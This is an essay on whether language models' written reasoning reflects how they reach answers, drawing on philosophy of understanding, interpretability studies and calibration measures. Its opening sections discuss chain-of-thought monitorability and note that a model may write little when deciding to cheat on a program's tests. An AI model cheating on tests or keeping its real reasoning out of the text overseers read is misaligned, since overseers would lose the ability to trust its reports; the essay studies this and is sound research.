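Some researchers think that nobody should read a model's written reasoning as a record of thought. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) don't deny that this text improves answers, but they suggest that it may do so by acting as an addition to the prompt, whether or not a person can make sense of it. Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to jog one's memory. On this view, readable passages may be accidental, and trust in an answer should come from checking it. The group also reports an experiment in which seeing the reasoning made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

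They argue that the "aha" DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes wrote in the middle of a solution can't express a sudden change of internal state, because each forward pass differs from the one before only in having one more token of input. This goes too far, since a model's activations could change because it has found a better approach, and that change could lead it to write "aha". But they are right that the word alone isn't enough to establish that this happened.

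Other researchers hold that the text carries information, at least on hard problems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory when a task is difficult enough, so people may be able to read some of its intermediate results.

Both sides can accept that the text helps to cause the answer, but they disagree about whether it does so through the meaning a human reader would find in it. The button problem is good evidence that it sometimes does, because the false sum led to exactly the wrong answer it implied. In the mazes, the model trained without search records solved only 10%, so the others apparently needed to write something, but a record of the wrong maze worked just as well. This is good evidence that a model can need the text without relying on the meaning people would find in it.

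It is unclear how far the maze result extends to large language models. The maze models learned only from mazes and search records, while large models learn from vast amounts of human text in which the steps are usually relevant to the answer. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after giving Qwen3 8B, an ordinary pre-trained model, extra training on mazes. This makes the result harder to dismiss, although it still involved special training on irrelevant records. The evidence is more mixed when models reason in English about mathematics, where many steps hardly affect the answer but a few largely determine it.

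Readers have the most reason to distrust written reasoning when the model can answer the question without it, as with a single-step sum or a multiple-choice question that includes a hint. The model can then write almost anything without changing its answer. In long calculations, the model needs its intermediate results more, and a reader is more likely to find them in the text.

Even when a model must write out its reasoning to reach an answer, it may leave out the steps that are easy to do silently. It may need pages of text to write a complicated program but hardly any to decide to cheat on the program's tests. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubts that the usual training for reasoning gives models any incentive to be faithful.

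Outsiders usually can't test any of this on the leading commercial models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their raw reasoning. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck then invited people to read its chain of thought. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he told Quanta Magazine. But the text OpenAI had released was a summary, which two experts had rewritten with help from another OpenAI model. Mathematicians can use such a summary to check whether the argument is valid, but they can't tell from it which of the original steps the model relied on or what the summary omits.

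## Understanding why an answer is true

*Understanding why* an answer is true means grasping the reasons that make it true, however one came by the answer.

### What it takes to grasp a reason

Nearly all philosophers who write about understanding agree that someone can accept a correct explanation without understanding it. In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) describes a driver whose 1991 Volkswagen has dead gauges. A mechanic says the cause is a bad ignition switch. The driver now has an excellent reason to believe this, but still has no idea how a bad switch could stop the gauges. The driver hasn't "grasped" the connection, and philosophers disagree about what grasping involves.

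The philosopher of science James Woodward sees understanding why an answer is true as the ability to answer "what if things had been different?" questions. Someone who understands why a steel ball falls 44.1 metres in 3 seconds can say that it would fall only about 7 metres in the same time on the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong, and that painting it red would make no difference.

Alison Hills describes a wider set of abilities, which she calls "cognitive control", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose p is true because of q. A person who understands why p is true can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also infer p from q and q from p, and do the same in a similar case. Someone might accept on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. If they have only a dim sense of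 how the two claims are related, they don't yet understand why giving is right.

Grimm argues that understanding is knowledge of what a thing depends on, with causes as the most familiar case. Grimm thinks the belief has to include a grasp of the dependence, so believing the right sentence is not enough, and uses Woodward's test to say what that grasp is. The accounts therefore overlap a good deal. Hills and Woodward focus on what a person can do. Grimm focuses on what a person knows, but holds that knowing it involves being able to do something with it.

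### A memorised explanation

Suppose a student has memorised the sentence "The ball's speed rises evenly to 29.4 metres per second, so it averages 14.7 over the 3 seconds and falls 44.1 metres." Someone who understood the sentence could work out that after 4 seconds the speed would be 39.2, the average 19.6 and the distance 78.4 metres, but the student can't. On all three accounts, the student doesn't understand the explanation, even though it is true.

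Memorising more sentences wouldn't necessarily help. Grimm points out that a student can accept each step of a teacher's proof, and the teacher's further explanation of each step, without seeing how the theorem depends on those steps.

The verdict is less clear if the student has memorised a procedure of multiplying the time by 9.8, halving the result and multiplying by the time again. That student can answer what-if questions about any fall time. But if someone throws the ball downwards at 10 metres per second, the procedure still gives 44.1 metres for 3 seconds, which is wrong. A student who reasons from the average speed can see that the speed now rises from 10 to 39.4 metres per second, with an average of 24.7, so the ball falls 74.1 metres. On Woodward's account, both students understand something about the fall, but the second understands more because they can answer a wider range of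 what-if questions.

The accounts also differ over whether people must be able to put their understanding into words. Hills's list includes giving an explanation, whereas Grimm has argued in later work that people can understand things they can't articulate. A master craftsman may know exactly how a change in the wood calls for a different stroke of the chisel without being able to say why.

### Whether the explanation has to be true

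Most philosophers think that understanding why something happened requires a true explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* quotes Hills as writing that "you cannot understand why p if p is false". The reason also has to be the right one. In an example of Grimm's, someone finds a refrigerator warm and unplugged and concludes that it stopped because it was unplugged. In fact, a short circuit broke it, and somebody then unplugged it for fear of fire. The person mistakenly feels that they understand why it stopped.

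Philosophers disagree more about understanding a whole subject, because science relies on simplifications. One of Linda Zagzebski's examples is the standard figure for how fast objects fall in a vacuum, which isn't strictly true because it ignores the gravity of everything except the Earth. Zagzebski thinks people still understand more by believing it than by struggling with the far more complicated truth. Duncan Pritchard replies that scientists can use a simplification without believing that it is exact. This seems right for the steel ball, since a student who knows that the figure of 44.1 metres ignores air resistance understands the fall better than one who thinks it is exact.

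### Understanding by luck

Philosophers are more divided about luck. Jonathan Kvanvig argues that understanding doesn't depend much on how a person came by a true explanation, as long as the explanation fits their evidence and they see how its parts connect. In one of Kvanvig's examples, a reader's dyslexia happens to turn every error in a bad history book into a truth. Kvanvig thinks the reader can come to understand the history.

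Grimm disagrees, arguing that a source that is right only by chance provides neither knowledge nor understanding. Grimm also lists Woodward among the philosophers of science who assume that understanding is a kind of knowledge.

Pritchard and Hills take a position between these two. Suppose faulty wiring burned down a house, and the owner could have asked many people why. Only one of them is reliable, and the others would have given a plausible but false account. By luck, the owner asks the reliable one. Pritchard and Hills think that the owner understands why the house burned down but doesn't *know* why, because the owner could so easily have asked someone else.

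Grimm replies that people tend to credit a person with knowledge in such cases too. In an example from John Hawthorne, six children each pick a book at random, and only one of the books correctly gives Vienna as the capital of Austria. When Hawthorne asks people which child knows the capital, they usually pick the child with that book. Experiments on whether people think understanding is compatible with luck have had mixed results, so intuition may not settle whether it is.

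The dispute affects what a test of a language model can establish. A model learns from a mixture of reliable and unreliable text. On Grimm's view, a model that picked up a true explanation from someone who was guessing doesn't understand, however many what-if questions it can answer. Chen and colleagues treat a requirement about a system's history as an optional addition to an account of understanding. An examiner who adopts this requirement has to look at the training data as well as the answers.

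### What a system can do and what it has inside

Chen and colleagues divide accounts of machine understanding into two main families: *ability-based* accounts, which define understanding by what a system can do, and *model-based* accounts, which define it by what the system has inside, such as an accurate representation of the subject. ("Model" here means that representation, not a language model.) Woodward's and Hills's accounts are ability-based. Accounts that treat understanding as knowledge are closer to the model-based family, although Grimm's also requires abilities.

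A system's abilities don't always match what it represents internally. One system trained on taxi routes became good at predicting them, but when researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its predictions, the map contained impossible streets. An ability-based account could credit the system with understanding how to get around the city, while a model-based account would count the map against it. Conversely, Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it, and suggest we might hesitate to say this person understands the law.

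Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues describe a similar failure in language models, "potemkin understanding", in which a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it. For example, a model might say that the first and third lines of an ABAB verse rhyme, then complete such a verse with a word that doesn't rhyme. Defining a concept isn't the same as explaining why something is true, but such a model is much like the student who memorised the sentence. It has the ability Hills describes to give an explanation, but not the ability to use it in a new case.

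On an ability-based account, this failure is itself a lack of understanding, but on a model-based account it is only evidence of one, because the language model might have an accurate representation that it doesn't always use.

### From memorised sums to a general procedure

Researchers can sometimes determine which mechanisms a network contains by examining its internals. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) bring together many such studies in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They think understanding consists of seeing connections, and that its highest form is *principled understanding*, in which a system stops relying on separate memorised facts and uses a principle that unifies them.

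Their main example is an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), who trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. In this arithmetic, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The researchers trained the network only on examples, without giving it the rule.

The model first memorised the training sums, so it soon got them all right but did badly on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. This improvement happened only when training penalised large weights, which favours a compact method over a large store of answers.

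Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network had learned. It turned each number into an angle, so that adding two numbers became rotating twice around a circle. To add a and b, it gave every possible answer c a score, roughly as follows:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), added up over five values of k

Here k is how many times the angle goes around the circle as a number goes from 0 to 113. For 55 + 71 and the right answer, 13, the quantity a + b − c is exactly 113, so the cosine is 1 for every k. The wrong answer 12 gets 0.998 when k is 1, which is too close to 1 to tell the two answers apart reliably. A larger k separates neighbouring answers better, and 12 gets −0.61 when k is 40. But it also creates false matches. For instance, 69 gets 0.998 when k is 2. It gets −1.00 when k is 1, so adding the cosines for several values of k removes the false match and gives 13 clearly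 the highest total.

The researchers also switched off different parts of the network at various points in training. They found that the rotation method had formed before accuracy on new sums rose sharply, and that the rise came as the network lost its memorised answers. For a while, the network contained a general procedure that its test scores barely reflected. That stage can count as progress towards understanding on a model-based account, but a strict ability-based account gives little reason to count it as such.

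Beckmann and Queloz argue that the finished circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. It relies on facts of geometry, unifies thousands of separate sums, and works on sums that were not in the network's training data.

This is a convincing case of a network replacing memorised answers with a principle. It is less clear whether the network understands *why* 55 + 71 is 13. It can compute what would happen if 71 were 72, which addresses Woodward's question, but not what would happen if the numbers wrapped around at 112, because its weights are fixed for 113. It also fails Hills's test, since it outputs only numbers and can't explain anything. Beckmann and Queloz themselves call this "crystallized" understanding, as opposed to "fluid" understanding, which would involve finding a new principle on the spot, as the ARC puzzles require.

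### Several mechanisms at once

Large language models seldom rely on a single procedure. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes every sport more likely. Another responds to the name, makes basketball more likely and suppresses the alternatives. Together they produce the answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of such mechanisms, ranging from memorised text and crude shortcuts to general principles, and mostly working in parallel without central control.

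A model can therefore have a good mechanism that doesn't determine its answer. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly processes the logical form of syllogisms, but other mechanisms respond to whether the content is plausible and can outweigh it. Models are less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than a sensible argument about apples and fruit, although both are valid.

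Other researchers have partly separated the two kinds of mechanism. When Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs, it became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning remained largely intact.

These findings undermine the claim that language models only match surface patterns. But they don't show that a principle was responsible for any particular right answer, because a shortcut may have produced it alone or been the deciding factor. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models do have some forms of understanding, but that even broad success can't justify trusting them as we would trust a person who relied on a few unifying principles. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people rely on shortcuts too, but argue that people can also override their shortcuts and look for simpler explanations.

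### Successful actions with wrong explanations

If understanding why something works helps people act, good explanations and successful actions should tend to go together. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested this on two technical tasks, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5. In each round, the model read measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting the system, chose a change, and saw the result.

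One task was to speed up ten standard programs by giving instructions to the compiler, the software that turns source code into something a processor can run. The available measurements showed only indirectly what the processor was doing. The other task was to tune the hyperparameters, or training settings, of a small image-recognition network. There the model had direct measurements of how large the network's errors were and how stable its training was.

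An action counted as successful if it improved performance. An explanation counted as correct if the measurement it named changed as the model had predicted.

| Task | Successful actions | Correct explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler optimisation | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

In one compiler case, Claude recommended processing several numbers at a time to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor can't find data in its fastest memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, so the speedup must have come from something else. In one tuning case, Claude correctly recognised that a change of training method had made training unstable. It then limited the size of the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights, but the network's error on held-out images rose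 from 0.77 to 1.17.

The two differences are 61 points apart, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The 30-point difference is also uncertain because the tuning task ran for ten rounds per trial, and Chacón Sartori doesn't say how many trials there were. If there was only one, the difference amounts to three rounds. An appendix reports much lower success rates for compiler actions, 33% when the model could see five earlier rounds and 20% when it could see ten. Chacón Sartori doesn't explain how these fit with the 72%. The scoring also works against compiler explanations, because a hypothesis about something nobody measured can't count as correct even if it is true.

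Chacón Sartori suggests that the reversal occurs because the model can observe causes more directly in one task than in the other. With poor measurements, it relies on rules of thumb from its training, which often work for reasons it can't identify. With good measurements, it can diagnose the problem but may not find the remedy. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ in difficulty and in the number of available actions (12 against 24). Chacón Sartori accepts that the experiment doesn't show which difference is responsible.

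The compiler results are the more serious problem for anyone who judges understanding by explanations. If both rates cover the same rounds, then in at least 31% of rounds the action succeeded but the explanation's prediction was wrong. The tuning results are less surprising, since a doctor can understand why a patient is ill and still have no effective treatment to offer.

### Acting for a reason

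Chacón Sartori goes further, concluding that the models' actions aren't based on their explanations at all. Philosophers call the missing link the *basing relation*, which connects a belief or action to the reason for which someone actually holds or performs it. A student who hears a sound explanation, ignores it and guesses the right answer has a good reason to believe the answer, but doesn't believe it *for* that reason. Chacón Sartori argues that genuine understanding requires an explanation that is consistent, fits the facts and guides what the system does.

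The experiments don't show that this guidance is missing. Limiting the gradients is a standard response to the instability that Claude had diagnosed, so Claude may well have chosen it because of the diagnosis. The action failed, but a good reason doesn't guarantee success, and an action based on a false reason can still succeed, as may have happened with the compiler.

A direct test would alter the diagnosis and check whether the model chooses a different action, much as Aravindan and Kejriwal inserted arithmetic errors into written reasoning to see whether the answer changed. Chacón Sartori tried settings that made the models reason for longer. The share of mismatches fell from 50% to 20%, but the programs didn't run any faster. This might mean better explanations don't lead to better actions. But Claude's extended reasoning also gave the worst performance, and fewer successful actions mean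 fewer chances for a success to come with a wrong explanation.

Understanding why an answer is true also doesn't require basing the answer on that understanding. The physics teacher who remembered "44.1" understood the fall but answered from memory.

### Proofs that don't explain

People can also have excellent grounds for accepting an answer without understanding why it is true. The whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, and in general the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1) / 2. One way to prove this is by induction. The formula is right when n is 1, since 1 × 2 / 2 = 1. If it is right for some n, then adding the next number gives:

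n(n + 1) / 2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2) / 2

This is the same formula with n + 1 in place of n, so the formula holds for every whole number. The proof is valid, and a proof checker would accept it. But somebody has to supply the formula beforehand, and a reader can check every line without learning where the formula came from.

Another proof is to write the numbers from 1 to 100 in a row, with the same numbers in reverse order underneath. Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so the two rows together make 10,100, and one row makes 5,050. If the list had contained only the odd numbers from 1 to 99, a reader who understood the pairing could see that there would be 50 columns, each adding up to 100, so the answer would be half of 5,000, or 2,500. Someone who had only checked the induction would have to find a new formula first.

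Woodward's what-if test can therefore distinguish the two readers, even though both know that the formula is correct. The what-if questions have to be about similar problems, because the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 couldn't have been different.

People who rely on the computer check of the Riemann hypothesis are in much the same position as the reader who has only checked the induction. If mathematicians later extract an explanation from the proof, they will understand more, but the theorem won't be any more correct.

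## Understanding why one's own method gets it right

Someone who understands why an answer is true may still be wrong about how they got it. Self-understanding means identifying the method a system actually used, explaining why that method gives right answers in the current conditions, and saying where it would fail.

### Casting out nines

Suppose a language model has learned to check multiplications with a trick called casting out nines. To check that 43 × 17 = 731, it adds up the digits of each number until one digit is left. That turns 43 into 7, 17 into 8, and 731 into 2 (7 + 3 + 1 = 11, and 1 + 1 = 2). Since 7 × 8 = 56, which also reduces to 2, the model accepts the answer.

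A right answer always passes because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. This holds because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 1. Whether a wrong answer fails depends on the mistake. The trick catches any single mistyped digit except a 0 typed for a 9 or the reverse, so it works well in an office where people mostly mistype single digits. But it can't detect digits in the wrong order, so 713 passes when the right answer is 731.

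Three models might all use this trick. The first correctly says that it compared sums of digits, but can't explain why this works or name a mistake the trick would miss. The second wrongly says that it multiplied the numbers out. If asked about casting out nines, it can explain the remainders and why the trick suits this office, but it doesn't realise that it uses the trick itself, and it has never considered that digits might be in the wrong order. The third also thinks it multiplied the numbers out, and can't explain why its checks usually work. But it has seen its own test results, so it warns that it misses digits in the wrong order.

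Each model has only one part of self-understanding. The case of the model that can explain the remainders is a little strained. Knowing why a method works is often the best way to find its limits, so this model could soon work out what the trick misses if it tried.

An outsider can have all three parts of this understanding about someone else's method. Pfungst had them about the method of the horse Clever Hans, though nothing suggests that Hans had any of them.

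### Asking what would break the answer

The easiest part to test is whether a system knows where it would fail. An examiner can ask the system which changes to a problem would make it go wrong, then make those changes and check. Suppose a model predicts that it will get 25 of 100 variants wrong. It then gets 20 wrong, including 15 that it predicted. The 20 failures measure its robustness, while the 15 correct predictions and 10 false alarms measure how well it knows its limits. A model can do poorly on the first measure and well on the second, since one that failed half the variants might still predict every failure.

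To predict a failure, a system has to judge both the right answer and the answer it would give. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) gives an example in which a model got both wrong. Researchers asked it to rewrite a maths problem so that the answer became 25. The right answer to its new problem was 22, and when they gave the problem back to it, the model answered 26.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested only whether models could predict their own answers. In one task, a model used a house's area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to judge whether it cost more than $1.5 million. There were only 1,600 possible houses, so the researchers asked about all of them and mapped exactly where the model's answer changed. They then asked the model to alter a house so that the model's answer would change, and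 showed it the altered house in a new conversation.

With no other instructions, the seven models nearly always flipped their verdicts, but they made much larger changes than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to make a house expensive, 46% of the time it described the biggest house allowed, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of every kind of room. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would flip the verdict, the models usually changed too little. On a similar task about people's incomes, their average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the tasks, they found the smallest effective change only 15% of the time.

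Unstable answers don't explain this. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed changes failed under every wording. Trouble with measuring changes doesn't explain it either, at least for o3, which always picked the closest of four houses to a given one. In the 30 samples of written reasoning that the researchers read from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never tried to predict its own verdict and often wrote as if the question were about another model. Telling it to predict its own verdicts raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues point out that the usual training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation.

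More recent results seem better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten open-weight models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own verdicts flipped. Larger models succeeded more often, and each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success.

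The difference probably comes from the tasks. Changing "terrible" to "great" in a film review would flip almost any reader's verdict, so a model can succeed just by understanding English. But a model needs some self-knowledge to predict the size at which its own price estimate for a house would cross $1.5 million. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that when a model first had to name the key evidence for its verdict, its edits more often changed words that people had marked as important, but flipped fewer verdicts. The explanations therefore looked better to people but were less accurate about the model.

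All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may know their limits better.

### What chicken-sexers know

Philosophers often use chicken-sexers, who sort day-old chicks by sex, as an example of skill without self-understanding. In the usual story, a sexer is almost always right but has no idea how. In another version, sexers believe they go by sight when they really go by smell.

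Real sexers report something like this. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes one saying of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". But sexers know more about their method than the usual story suggests. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. Carlson could circle the spot that matters, a bump the size of a pinhead that sexers call the bead. Some sexers described males as "round" and females as "pointy". Biederman and Shiffrar worked out that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females, and Carlson agreed that this difference tells the sexes apart.

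They then showed people 18 pictures of chicks, mostly of rare and difficult types. Novices got 60.5% right at first. Those who then spent about a minute reading instructions on where to look and what shape to look for got 84% right, while those without instructions didn't improve. Five professional sexers averaged 72%. The pictures gave no smell cues, so the professionals must have been able to use sight.

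The novices hadn't become better sexers than the professionals, who reported being right more than 99% of the time with live chicks. Most of the professionals had reservations about working from pictures, and Biederman and Shiffrar suspect this is because a sexer can press on a live chick's bead and watch its shape change. Carlson had called one of the females "difficult", and all five professionals got it wrong. So these sexers had some idea of where their method would fail, even though none remembered seeing a simple diagram of the bead in training.

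The smell version may be only a story, but Horsey describes a well-documented case of people being wrong about their own method. Most fluent readers think they recognise whole words at a glance. But when researchers asked people whether a word named a flower, many said yes to "rows", which sounds like "rose". They must have been turning letters into sounds without realising it. Fluent readers therefore have a reliable method but are often wrong about what it is.

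### Norman and Truetemp

Two imaginary cases remove self-understanding entirely. In 1980, the philosopher Laurence BonJour described Norman, a man with completely reliable clairvoyance and no evidence for or against having it. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour later retold the story about a woman called Amanda, and argued that, as far as she can tell, her beliefs are no better than "a stray hunch or arbitrary conviction". He thinks neither of them has knowledge.

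*Knowledge and Reliability* (Nagel, 2012) quotes Keith Lehrer's case of Mr. Truetemp in full. During brain surgery, a surgeon implanted a device that measures the temperature and makes Mr. Truetemp think of the right figure, but didn't tell him about it. He finds himself thinking that it is 104 degrees, which it is. He is slightly puzzled by these thoughts but accepts them and never looks at a thermometer. Lehrer asks whether he knows the temperature, and answers "Surely not."

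Truetemp would do very well on a perturbation test. If the temperature rose to 105, he would think "105", and if somebody painted the room, his answer wouldn't change. His beliefs are also sensitive and safe in the philosophical sense. But he can't identify his method, explain why it works, or say that it would fail if the sensor on his scalp were covered. So someone can have a reliable, robust method without self-understanding, whether or not Lehrer is right about knowledge.

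### Externalists and internalists

For *externalists* such as Alvin Goldman, a reliable method is enough to justify a belief, even if the believer is not aware that the method is reliable. *Internalists* such as BonJour require the believer to have access to some reason for thinking the belief is true. *Spectrum Epistemology* uses the case of Norman to argue for an intermediate view, in which a reliably produced belief has some legitimacy even if the believer has no evidence for it.

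Ordinary perception is the externalist's best example. Most people who see a tree in good light couldn't explain why their eyesight is reliable, but few would deny that they know the tree is there. BonJour thinks they need a further reason to trust such beliefs, and warns of an "immediate and catastrophic" scepticism without one. *Externalism and Conditional Reasons* imagines someone replying that seeing the tree in good light is reason enough, and asks what would be irrational about that reply. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, also argues that BonJour's case depends on a questionable idea of what responsible believers must do.

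Norman and Truetemp are harder for externalists to dismiss. Goldman shares the intuition that Amanda and Truetemp lack knowledge, but thinks it is misleading. On his account, people judge a belief by comparing its source with familiar good sources, such as sight and memory. Clairvoyance and implants don't resemble any of these, so people rate them lower even though they are reliable. Nagel objects that this might explain why people hesitate over the cases, but not why they deny that the characters have knowledge.

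Nagel defends externalism differently, by questioning whether Truetemp's beliefs are reliable. A strange thought comes into Truetemp's head, and he accepts it without checking where it came from. People who do that are usually wrong, even if the device producing the thoughts in this case is very accurate. An internalist can reply that the device makes Truetemp accept only the accurate thoughts it produces, so the whole process is reliable. Nagel answers that such a mind would be so unlike ours that our intuitions about it are weak evidence.

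This answer weakens the cases as objections to externalism. It also gives an externalist a reason to value self-understanding, because people catch some of their mistakes by asking where a thought came from. For example, someone who half-remembers eating eggs for breakfast might realise the memory is from yesterday.

### Sosa's two kinds of knowledge

Ernest Sosa tries to keep what is right in both views by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. *Animal knowledge* is a belief that a person gets right through their competence, whether or not they know anything about that competence. *Reflective knowledge* also requires some understanding of how the belief came about and why its source is trustworthy. Someone who sees a tree has animal knowledge that it is there. If they also understand that their eyesight is good and the light is normal, they have reflective knowledge.

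Reflective knowledge is close to self-understanding, and it faces a well-known objection. Suppose a person can't know anything without knowing that their method is reliable. They must have used some method to find out that it is reliable, so they must also know that this second method is reliable, and so on. The chain never ends, so nobody would know anything.

Sosa can reply that animal knowledge has no such requirement. A person's knowledge of their own eyesight can itself be animal knowledge, so the regress stops after one step. For example, Truetemp could compare his thoughts with a wall thermometer for a month and learn that they are accurate. He wouldn't also need to prove that the thermometer works.

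The philosopher Hilary Kornblith objects that a belief about one's own reliability is just another belief, and people are often wrong about themselves, so adding it need not improve anything. The added belief helps only if it comes from a check that can catch mistakes the original method misses. The wall thermometer provides such a check because it doesn't share the implant's faults. If Truetemp only asked himself whether his temperature thoughts felt right, he would learn nothing about whether they were accurate.

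### A model without beliefs

Norman and Truetemp have beliefs, but philosophers disagree about whether language models do. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) ask whether GPT-4 can really "know" that the Earth is round, and find that language model researchers use the idea of knowledge inconsistently.

There are several ways to avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing beliefs with internal representations that have the same sort of content. The philosopher L. A. Paul proposes a separate concept, *model knowledge*, for what language models have. Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that the existing concept of *tacit knowledge* is enough, because models can meet the conditions Martin Davies set for it in 1990, although Davies thought neural networks couldn't. One condition is that a single internal state must be responsible for all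 the answers that fit a rule. EQUATION seems to meet this condition because it calculates every distance with one formula, while LOOK-UP doesn't because it takes each distance from a separate table entry.

A separate concept like Paul's lets us restate the Truetemp case for machines. Suppose training has given a model a circuit that adds numbers reliably, much as the surgeon gave Truetemp his device. We can credit the model with model knowledge of the sums without deciding whether it believes them. We can then ask whether it also has model knowledge of the circuit. For that, it would need an internal representation that changes when its method changes and affects what it writes about itself. If the circuit adds correctly and no such representation exists, the model has model knowledge of the sums but not of how it gets them.

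A new name doesn't settle the old dispute, however, because an externalist could still define model knowledge as reliable output while an internalist asked for more. But both could agree on whether the model has the representation of its own method.

Language models also differ from Truetemp in that they will usually offer an explanation of their answers when asked, whereas he is puzzled by his thoughts and cannot explain them. In that respect, a model is more like the fluent reader who is sure that they recognise whole words.

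### What a robust system would gain

If a system is already robust to the changes its users will meet, self-understanding won't make its answers under those changes more correct. It becomes useful when users reach the limits of that robustness.

The most obvious benefit is that the model can warn users which answers may be wrong. The model that flagged 25 of its 100 variants got 70 of the other 75 right, so 93% of its unflagged answers were correct, compared with 80% overall. Users would have to check the 25 flagged answers, ten of which were right.

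A known method is also easier to correct and to teach. In 1940, Britain urgently needed people who could identify aircraft. It had a few expert plane-spotters, but Horsey reports that they didn't know how they had learned the skill or how to teach it, so instructors had to develop the training partly by trial and error. But once Biederman and Shiffrar had described the bead, novices needed only a minute to improve. A program that knew it was using EQUATION's formula, and that the formula leaves out drag, would know what to add before predicting how far a feather falls.

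The hardest test of whether people understand their own method is a condition that nobody has met before. Experienced birdwatchers can often identify a distant bird by its general look, which they call its "jizz", though they generally want some other confirmation. Horsey tells of a group who saw a wading bird with a jizz that none of them recognised. When the bird came closer, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. The birdwatchers had known that something was unusual, but they couldn't say which feature was confusing them.

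An explanation of why a method works is especially valuable here because it identifies the conditions the method depends on. Suppose the office that uses casting out nines starts taking figures by telephone, and staff begin to write digits in the wrong order. A model can tell that the check is no longer safe to rely on if it can explain that the check works because most mistakes affect a single digit, but not if it can only describe the check as comparing sums of digits.

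## Knowing that an answer is right without knowing why

A system may be good at judging which of its answers are right without knowing how it reached them or why its method works. Its confidence can resemble the birdwatchers' sense that something was odd about the tailless wading bird.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. When a well-calibrated system reports 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort N answers into groups with similar confidence and average the mismatches, where nᵢ is the number of answers in group i:

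calibration error = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |share right in group i − average confidence in group i|

*Discrimination* means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A common measure, known as AUROC, compares every right answer with every wrong one:

discrimination = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

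Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets seven right, and reports 70% confidence every time. Its calibration error is zero because its confidence equals the share of answers it got right. But its confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. All 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, and each tie counts as half, so the discrimination score is 10.5 / 21 = 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about any system whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy.

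*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes the opposite case, in which a person reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. If a second model did this on the same ten questions, its discrimination would be perfect, but its calibration would be very poor, with an error of (0.7 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.31.

Two models with opposite faults can get nearly the same score. The Brier score is the average of (c − z)², where c is the confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.21 and the second 0.20.

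The second model's fault is much easier to fix. Once users notice that "80%" always accompanies a wrong answer, they can discard those answers. Nothing similar would help with the first model, because its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right.

### Judging the question instead of the answer

The first model could have arrived at 70% just by knowing its average score. A system can also do fairly well on discrimination by judging only the question. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of 50 short questions about familiar topics and 50% of 50 long questions about obscure ones. An outsider who knows these rates could report 90% for every short question and 50% for every long one without reading any answers. The outsider would have a calibration error of zero and a discrimination score of 0.74.

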